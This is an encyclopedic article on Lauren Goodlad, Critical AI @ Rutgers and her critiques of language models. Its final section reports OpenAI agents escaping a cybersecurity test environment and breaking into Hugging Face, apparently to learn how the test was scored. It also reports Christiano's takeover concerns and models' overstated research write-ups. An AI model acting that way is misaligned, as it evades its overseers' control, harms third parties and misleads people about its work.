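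The format was much like the one Goodlad had used at the Unit for Criticism. Participants read a text beforehand, discussed it with people from other disciplines and then published responses on a blog. Goodlad wrote up the first workshop, and undergraduates at both universities wrote up others. The recordings and posts let people who had missed a meeting follow it later. In *The 2024 Critical AI Funding Landscape*, Leonard (2024) complains that many projects in the field announce events online but never report what happened at them, a failing that Critical AI @ Rutgers avoided.

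Goodlad told the School of Arts and Sciences that "critical" does not have to mean negative or even sceptical. The workshop announcement was less neutral, calling the belief that GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, understood language "mistaken" and the rush to build on such models misguided. Participants could disagree, but the organisers had already taken a side on some of the questions up for discussion.

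The group turned to chatbots early. On November 29, 2022, the day before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus spoke on whether language models could be a basis for general intelligence. According to Rutgers University, Critical AI @ Rutgers held a discussion in February 2023 on the future of human writing, with two scholars of literature and rhetoric and two AI researchers. One of the AI researchers, Sam Bowman of New York University, was then a visiting researcher at the AI company Anthropic. Goodlad and Anna Mills, a college writing teacher, also wrote a post on adapting writing courses to language models.

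### The journal

Duke University Press published the first issue of *Critical AI* in autumn 2023. Goodlad and Bode edited the issue, titled "Data Worlds", and co-wrote its introduction. Rutgers University's announcement of the issue listed an essay by Christopher Newfield on treating different kinds of knowledge as equals, a manifesto by the artist Sam Lavigne on "scrapism", and an interview with the design scholar Sasha Costanza-Chock. Newfield and Costanza-Chock had both taken part in the workshops, so the issue grew partly out of them.

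Goodlad and Stone then edited a two-part issue on large language models, published in April and October 2024. The journal publishes two issues a year and reached its fourth volume in 2026. It has 29 associate editors from fields such as computing, law, anthropology and art, including Bender, Noble and the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. The list is good evidence of Goodlad's connections, though it shows little about how much work each editor does.

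According to the submission rules on Duke University Press' *Critical AI* page, authors should define specialist terms and discuss particular technologies instead of "AI" in general. The editors reject work written substantially by a language model, and authors must disclose and cite any use of one. The journal follows a humanities format with few section headings, which may make it less familiar to the technologists the editors hope to reach.

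### Design justice and the Pretoria institute

The interview with Costanza-Chock introduced the journal's readers to design justice, the idea that the people a technology affects should take part in designing it. This idea became central to Goodlad's later projects. Workshop participants had discussed "Nothing About Us Without Us", a chapter of Costanza-Chock's 2020 book on the subject, in December 2021.

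In July 2024 Goodlad took this approach to the University of Pretoria in South Africa, as lead investigator for Design Justice AI, a two-week institute. The Mellon Foundation and the Consortium of Humanities Centers and Institutes sponsored it, with the Australian National University and the University of Connecticut as partners. The organisers had money to bring more than a dozen early-career scholars. Goodlad explained that most training data comes from North Americans and Europeans who speak English or another dominant language. She asked what people elsewhere might lose if their writers and artists came to rely on models that left out their cultures.

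The project also included people building language technology. Vukosi Marivate, who holds a chair in data science at Pretoria, had spoken at Rutgers in December 2022 about getting African languages better represented in computing. He returned for a follow-up event there in May 2025 and discussed adapting large language models to languages with little data. His work is the most practical answer to Goodlad's question, because it tries to give speakers of those languages their own models. At the same event, Goodlad, Stone and the anthropologist Webb Keane discussed how their disciplines might help test machine intelligence. The next day the group held a public event at the university's art museum, with music, student research and a lecture by the artist Molly Crabapple.

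By then the group had lost some of its funding. In April 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, cancelled an NEH grant that supported Goodlad's work, according to *Lauren Goodlad*, a profile by the University of California Humanities Research Institute. The profile does not name the grant, but it was probably the one for Design Justice Labs, a shared website for teaching and research on generative AI, since the NEH-funded workshops with Australia had ended in 2022.

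The NEH had been expanding its support for this kind of research before the cancellation. In 2024 it awarded about $500,000 each to five university centres on AI, none of them at Rutgers, and Leonard expected five more awards in 2025. He had warned that funders' interest depended partly on an AI boom that might not last, but the boom was still under way when the government withdrew Goodlad's money. She had other support, including a National Science Foundation planning grant, led by Stone, to study the teaching of college writing. Design Justice Labs also continued, and its first group of Rutgers fellows presented their projects in May 2025 with money from a programme of the university's chancellor.

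### Teaching people to study chatbots

Goodlad's group uses the term "critical AI literacies" for teaching people to study chatbots as researchers instead of adopting them as users. In 2023, she and Sharon Stoerger drafted the first version of the group's main teaching guide with a Rutgers advisory council on AI and the university's office for teaching and assessment. Bender advised on an early draft. Many others have since added to the guide, and the group revises it for new semesters.

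The fall 2025 version of *Teaching Critical AI Literacies*, a guide by Goodlad and Stoerger (2023) and later co-authors, explains how language models work before turning to their harms. It warns about the "ELIZA effect", named after a 1960s chatbot, which is people's tendency to credit a program with understanding because it talks like a person. It also argues that using text from a chatbot borders on plagiarism, because the user cannot know whose work the model drew on. Citing the chatbot does not solve this, according to the guide, since the chatbot's own sources stay hidden in the training data.

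The guide includes exercises for each topic. In one, students describe an AI from a film or novel, explain as well as they can how it is supposed to work, and compare it with a real chatbot. Another uses "Dear Sydney", a Google advertisement from the 2024 Olympics in which a father asks a chatbot to help his daughter write to an athlete she admires. Students discuss why so many people disliked it and what it means to write a letter. Literature teachers are well suited to ask these questions, which require no technical training.

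Some of the advice is dated. The authors say that generative AI tools are not search engines and that the models do not work by searching the web. That is true of a language model alone, but many chatbots now search the web and link to pages they find. The authors acknowledge that Google's products have blurred the distinction. Students still need to check whether a linked page supports the answer, and teaching them to do so is more useful than a general warning that these tools are not search engines.

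The guide is also in some tension with the idea of students as researchers. A researcher should be able to reach an unexpected conclusion, but the guide presents most of its exercises as ways of learning about harms that its authors have already identified. The "Dear Sydney" exercise, for example, has students consider why the advertisement failed, though they might also ask whether some people would value such help. The exercise on fictional AI gives students more room to find things out.

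Critical AI @ Rutgers offers a separate guide for students, which the teaching guide recommends for starting class discussions. Both were available in 2026, when the group was preparing another revision of the longer guide. Design Justice Labs publishes peer-reviewed teaching materials and student-led research for free.

Goodlad has also taken the programme to other universities. In September 2026 she gave a workshop at Duke with the English department and the North Carolina branch of the American Association of University Professors. *Lauren Goodlad, "Teaching Critical AI Literacies"* (Franklin Humanities Institute, 2026) criticises institutions that set vague standards for "AI literacy" while consulting teachers little or not at all. The alternative is for teachers and students to decide together what a particular course needs. Critical AI literacies are therefore partly a proposal about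 who should run a university, a subject Goodlad had already put on the programme at Illinois.

### Who founded Critical AI?

Duke University Press calls Goodlad the journal's "Editor in Chief and Cofounder" but names no other founder. CREATE (2023), a digital humanities programme at the University of Amsterdam, also called her the journal's co-founder when it invited her to speak. The description is reasonable, since she co-edited the first issue and has led the journal from the start. Bode's work on the workshops and that issue gives her an obvious claim to share the credit, although Duke lists her as an associate editor.

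Goodlad chairs the initiative, but a steering committee organises and leads it, according to the Rutgers Center for Cultural Analysis. "Chair" and "lead organiser" describe her role better than "founder", which could obscure the contribution of Stone, who has worked with her on events, the journal and grants since the first public series.

Critical AI studies has no single founder. Jonathan Roberge and Michael Castelle had used the name in the subtitle of a 2021 book on machine learning, and Rita Raley and Jennifer Rhee published their special issue in June 2023, a few months before Goodlad's journal appeared. Raley and Rhee called critical AI "a field in formation" and wanted scholars to gain practical knowledge of the technology by working with it. Their main example was the artist Anna Ridler, who made her own training data by photographing thousands of tulips and labelling them by hand.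 Goodlad has emphasized teaching and public participation more, but the two approaches overlap. Raley sits on the journal's advisory board, and she and Goodlad gave the Amsterdam talk together in October 2023. Leonard's 2024 survey took its definition of the field from Raley and Rhee.

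## Her arguments about language models and AI risk

### The 2021 letter

Goodlad set out much of her case against language models in 2021, before ChatGPT, in a letter to *PMLA*, the journal of the Modern Language Association. She was responding to an editor's column in the journal by the critic Wai Chee Dimock about a convention session on AI that included four Microsoft researchers. Goodlad thanked Dimock for starting the conversation but asked how literature scholars were supposed to judge such presentations when the loudest advocates of AI included some of the world's most profitable companies.

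Her technical argument was that existing AI was narrow, in that it found patterns in huge amounts of data but had no model of the world. A program could translate French without understanding it, or beat the best Go player without any sense of winning. She cited the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who says such systems cannot ask "why?" or "what if?", and added that they could not advance a hypothesis or grasp cause and effect. She thought future programs might answer factual questions reliably or write something like a Wikipedia article, but would help produce new ideas only by assisting people.

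Goodlad's arguments about language models relied largely on the "stochastic parrots" paper by Bender, Gebru and colleagues. The paper argued that these models were unreliable, used too much energy and absorbed the biases of huge, undocumented datasets. Google ordered Gebru, who co-led its ethics team, to retract the paper and, in Goodlad's account, fired her when she asked why.

Dimock agreed with the letter and suggested more reading, including Shoshana Zuboff's work on companies that profit from predicting what people will do. Zuboff's examples came mostly from search engines and social media. They supported Goodlad's concern about corporate power but had little bearing on what language models could do.

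The claim about hypotheses is now wrong. In May 2026, as The Decoder reported, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In October, Anthropic announced that an internal Claude model had found, with no human input, the core of a new algorithm for the logic problem 3-SAT. The algorithm is faster than a widely used assumption in computer science had allowed. Both models found something that experts had not expected to exist, which is advancing a hypothesis in any ordinary sense.

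Experimental research is a better test of a model's grasp of cause and effect than mathematics, which has no causes in it, and here Goodlad's scepticism has more support. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported, in "Can AI automate AI R&D yet?", that it had asked two models to invent a method for training AI and compared the results with a recent human method the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups also overstated their findings. The models were poor at this kind of research, but that does not show they had no grasp of causes, since a weak human researcher might have done equally badly.

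Goodlad was writing about the systems of 2020, and she expected AI research to keep making "impressive strides". But she described the limits as those of data-driven technology in general, and the models of 2026 are still data-driven.

### From ChatGPT to "Beyond Chatbot-K"

Goodlad returned to the comparison with human thought in *Now the Humanities Can Disrupt “AI”*, which she wrote with the literary scholar Sam Baker for *Public Books* in 2023. A machine learning model needs thousands of pictures to tell a kangaroo from an elephant, while a toddler needs only a few examples and also knows that a kangaroo on a cup is not an animal. Goodlad and Baker concluded that machine "intelligence" has little in common with human thinking, and that people who admire AI and people who fear it are both wrong to compare the two. They wanted the humanities to have a say in what happened next, but they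 did not want teachers to "kill ChatGPT".

The comparison with a toddler shows well how differently people and models learn. In her 2026 interview with University of California Press, Goodlad said that a person would need about 20,000 years to read what a model trains on. But inefficient learning can still produce a very capable system, so the comparison is weaker evidence of what models will eventually be able to do.

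In *Critical AI Literacy*, her slides for a July 2023 library webinar, Goodlad (2023) predicted that teachers and students would find good reasons to use some chatbots for the tasks they do best. She did not count college writing among those tasks, because its purpose is to teach research, communication and critical thinking. In 2026 she suggested that chatbots might be used for auditing, and in computer science courses once students have learned the core skills.

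"Beyond Chatbot-K", the 2024 special issue she edited with Matthew Stone, got its subtitle from the version numbers companies give their models. Goodlad and Stone thought companies used these numbers to make progress look unstoppable. They expected GPT-5 soon after the issue, and when it came out, Goodlad considered it one of OpenAI's least impressive launches. In August 2026 she told University of California Press that there was "hardly a sentence" in the issue she would not stand behind. She also said technology companies were working to create the perception that AI was evolving quickly.

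The issue covered much more than the speed of progress, and not all of its essays depend on what models can do. *Harriet Tubman's Deep Voice*, by Wallace and Peeler, begins with a genealogy website's tool that makes people in old photographs blink, smile and turn their heads. Its questions about how companies use images of the dead will still be relevant when better models appear. Her remark about perception, however, has aged badly. A disappointing launch in 2025 was some evidence that progress had slowed, but the mathematical results of 2026 are much stronger evidence that it had not. Companies do exaggerate, but the technology has also improved very quickly.

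### Signifiers without signs

More recently, Goodlad has tried to explain why a model that produces fluent text still does not use language as people do. She wrote mainly for literary critics, first in *Toward a Critical Theory of Active Language*, an essay for the University of California Humanities Research Institute, and then in a 2026 essay in the journal *Representations*.

The argument starts with Ferdinand de Saussure, the Swiss linguist who divided a sign into two parts. The signifier is the sound or written mark, such as the letters of the word "tree", and the signified is the concept that goes with it. Saussure also separated *langue*, a language as a system of signs, from *parole*, the acts of people using it. When a guest says "It's cold in here" to get the host to close a window, the grammar and vocabulary belong to *langue*, and the guest's use of them is *parole*.

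Saussure studied *langue* and set *parole* aside. Goodlad argues that literary critics did the same in the 1980s, when many of them treated literary texts as self-contained systems and paid little attention to the activity of writing. They thought they were following the French philosopher Jacques Derrida, but she thinks he had been moving away from that approach. At a conference in 1971, Derrida described communication as depending on someone's wish to say something meaningful. His term for this was *vouloir-dire*, French for "meaning", which Goodlad translates as "the desire to say". Writing separates that desire from the marks on the page, because the writer is usually absent when someone reads them. Readers may therefore misunderstand, but a person still meant something.

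She also draws on the psycholinguist Herbert Clark, who built on the philosopher J. L. Austin's work on speech as action. For Clark, people use language when they want others to recognise what they mean. A language model trains on the marks people leave when they do this. Goodlad concludes that it learns from signifiers, not signs, and so does not understand language as a reader does. She thinks critics should find this easy to accept because they already teach writing as a process and not just a product.

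The point about desire is stronger than the point about signs. A model can produce "It's cold in here" without being cold or wanting a window closed. But Saussure held that concepts get their value partly from their relations with one another. His example was the French *mouton*, which covers both the animal and the meat, while English divides them between "sheep" and "mutton". A model can learn that difference from the contexts in which the words appear. If concepts depend on such relations, some of what Saussure called the signified may be present in the training data.

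#### Underwood's objection

Ted Underwood, Goodlad's former colleague at Illinois, has made a related argument against dismissing language models as parrots. According to *the third Yes*, an essay on language models and literary theory, he sees them as something like structuralism happening in public. Structuralism, the body of theory that grew out of Saussure's work, finds meaning in a shared system of signs more than in any one speaker's intention. On this view, calling a model a parrot misses the point because the model is imitating a whole culture's patterns of language, which carry meaning whether or not the model intends anything.

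In his 2025 book *Language Machines*, Leif Weatherby argues that humanities scholars lost the ability to study language as an object when they moved from structuralism to poststructuralism. Goodlad thinks almost the reverse, that poststructuralist critics stayed too close to *langue*. A scholar whom Robin Manley interviewed for the *Journal of the History of Ideas* blog makes a similar complaint, that sharply separating people from machines lets critics keep treating intention or reference as the essence of language without looking at the technology.

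Goodlad's best reply is in a footnote to the essay on active language. She argues that a language model is not *langue*. *Langue* is an idealised picture of a whole language, and it makes sense only in contrast to *parole*. A model is built statistically from particular texts, and human workers then adjust it. She thinks a model is closer to the work of the American linguist Zelig Harris, whose distributional hypothesis says roughly that words with similar meanings appear in similar contexts. For example, "tea" and "coffee" both appear near "cup" and "drink".

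This is a good answer to anyone who says that models have turned Saussure's system into a machine. It is less effective against Underwood, who needs only the weaker claim that patterns in text carry meaning worth studying. Harris's hypothesis supports that claim. Goodlad can accept that claim and still say that a pattern differs from a person trying to make a point, but calling a model a "parrot" then describes what it lacks and little of what it has learned.

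Goodlad and Underwood also differ in emphasis on how people should live with chatbots. In *social effects of machine learning*, Underwood compares the bots that people were talking to on Bluesky in 2026 to the puppets on *Sesame Street*. He notes that people can enjoy make-believe without claiming that Big Bird has conscious experience. Goodlad agrees that nobody should mock people who like chatbots. But in their teaching guide, she, Stoerger and their co-authors warn that companies design chatbots to seem human and profit when people form attachments to them. The makers of a puppet show have no comparable incentive to keep a lonely viewer talking. The guide mentions a wrongful death lawsuit against OpenAI and leaked guidelines in which Meta allowed sexualised conversations with minors.

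#### Writing subjects

The essay on active language comes from Goodlad's current book project, *The Lifecycle of Writing Subjects*, whose title plays on a novella by Ted Chiang. She uses "writing subjects" to mean people who actively use written language. Her first example is Winston Smith in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, who sits down out of sight of the telescreen to start a diary and finds that he has forgotten what he wanted to say. Goodlad compares this with her own experience in August 2025, when she opened a blank page in Microsoft Word and found the Copilot chatbot, which she had not asked for. She felt that Microsoft was trying to turn her from a writer into a "generative AI user".

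Goodlad knows that comparisons with Orwell are overused, and this one exaggerates the threat, since Winston Smith risks death or 25 years in a labour camp and she faced an unwanted feature in her word processor. The comparison is more convincing as a point about defaults. If every blank page comes with an offer to fill it, people may stop working out what they want to say before they notice they have made a choice. She takes this concern from the political theorist Langdon Winner, who warned in 1983 that people sleepwalk into new ways of living when they treat technologies as mere technical updates.

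### Data positivism and scaling

Goodlad and Katherine Bode use the term "data positivism" for the belief that more data makes findings more certain, whatever errors, biases and omissions the data contains. The problem with this belief is that more data can contain the same bias. For example, if a company has rarely hired people from certain backgrounds, ten times as many of its past decisions will describe the same preference more precisely, and a model that learns from them may repeat it. Goodlad told the Rutgers School of Arts and Sciences in 2023 that predictions are often biased against people whom the training data leaves out or marginalizes.

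She finds the same belief in academic work, where some researchers use language models to generate data they would once have collected. She and Stone call the underlying assumption, that getting an answer faster is always better, the "myth of frictionless knowing". But a student may learn through the slow work of finding the answer.

In a note to the essay on active language, Goodlad applies the term to predictions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most kinds of intellectual work. She says enthusiasts who expect AGI because of "pseudo-scientific scaling 'laws'" confuse language with training data and forget that the data began as people's speech and writing.

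Scaling laws describe how a model's errors in predicting text fall as developers use more data, larger models and more computing power. A simple version for computing power is:

prediction error = a × (computing power)^−b

Researchers estimate the numbers a and b from experiments. If b is 0.05, ten times as much computing power cuts the error by about 11%, and a hundred times as much cuts it by about 21%. Researchers can fit the curve to small models and check it against larger ones, so "pseudo-scientific" is the wrong word for the laws themselves. Goodlad's objection to the conclusion people draw from them is stronger. The equation predicts errors on text, but not the level of error at which a model could run a laboratory or a company, so anyone who forecasts AGI from it needs other evidence for that step.

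### Labour, consent, energy and power

Goodlad's economic and political objections depend much less on what models can do. She describes "AI" as a marketing label for statistical models that use enormous resources. Bender (2026) agrees and points out that the computer scientist John McCarthy coined the term in 1955 for a grant proposal. This history explains why the label is so vague, but models sold under a misleading name can still work.

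Her argument about labour concerns the people who label data, rate answers and filter out harmful material. Many work for low pay in poorer countries, and users rarely hear about them. Goodlad says that models need so many of these workers because they do not understand language. That explanation is open to question, since developers also train models on mathematics and computer code that software can check automatically. The complaint about the workers' conditions does not depend on it, because they deserve fair pay whether or not models understand language.

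She objects that companies copied writers' and artists' work from the internet without their consent, and without paying or crediting them. Courts may decide that some of this copying was legal, but her moral objection would remain. A company could answer it by training only on licensed work, though this would not change how well its model understood language. Consent also matters within universities. *Provocations from the Humanities for Generative AI Research* (2025), by another group of scholars, ends by urging resistance to the "extraction" of humanities research by computer science. That is a useful warning for Goodlad's approach, which depends on the two fields working together.

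The guide by Goodlad and Stoerger cites an estimate that asking ChatGPT a question takes about ten times as much energy as an ordinary web search. Figures for a single query soon go out of date as models and hardware change, so the guide's figures for total demand are more informative. Data centres used 4.4% of US electricity in 2023, and by one projection AI alone could use as much by 2028 as 22% of American households. More efficient models might not reduce the total if people use them much more.

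These complaints share a concern about concentrated power. In the essay on active language, Goodlad quotes the antitrust writer Matthew Stoller's estimate that "between ten and twenty men" are directing the spending on AI infrastructure. She fears that a few companies will control how people write, learn and work. She also told University of California Press that models often cost more than the workers they are meant to replace, and can rarely replace them. This claim is in tension with her fear of concentrated power. If the models were that poor, their owners would have trouble keeping so much control, while better models would make her warning more urgent.

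Goodlad supports using machine learning to find patterns in carefully chosen data for specific purposes, such as reading medical scans, studying the climate or developing drugs, as long as experts in those subjects take part.

### Human-level AI and catastrophe

In the 2021 letter, Goodlad wrote that sensational media coverage encourages exaggerated ideas of AI's abilities and "Terminator-like scenarios". But she thought AI clearly could increase inequality, concentrate power and harm living things, and she asked who benefits from making people afraid of the future. She wrote that if chatbots ever replaced schools, it would be because democracy had failed.

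In the letter, the essay on active language and the 2026 interview, Goodlad neither estimates the risk of human extinction nor discusses whether an AI system could escape its developers' control. Her dismissal of scaling laws is a view about predictions of AGI, not a full position on existential risk.

Some leading AI researchers think that risk is close. According to Forbes Australia, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that there was a high risk of AI taking over within three years. He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to cheat. Geoffrey Hinton, who did much of the early work on neural networks, said that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to keep it under control.

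Christiano's argument requires a system that is good at getting results and has learned to pursue the wrong ones. Such a system need not understand language as a person does or want to say anything, so Goodlad's work on signifiers and *parole* does not answer the argument, even if she is right about language.

The difference became clearer in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation group METR later found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. Platformer complained in *A big week for AI denialism* that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the attack implied. The attack was far from a takeover, but it involved the kind of cheating that worries Christiano, and the agents carried it out regardless of what they understood.

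Goodlad has since written about the Hugging Face hack herself. In September, *Critical AI* announced that "Intromaxxing", her introduction to its October 2026 issue, would discuss current events, including the craze for "token-maxxing" and the continuing news coverage of the hack (Goodlad, 2026, *SNEAK PREVIEW*).
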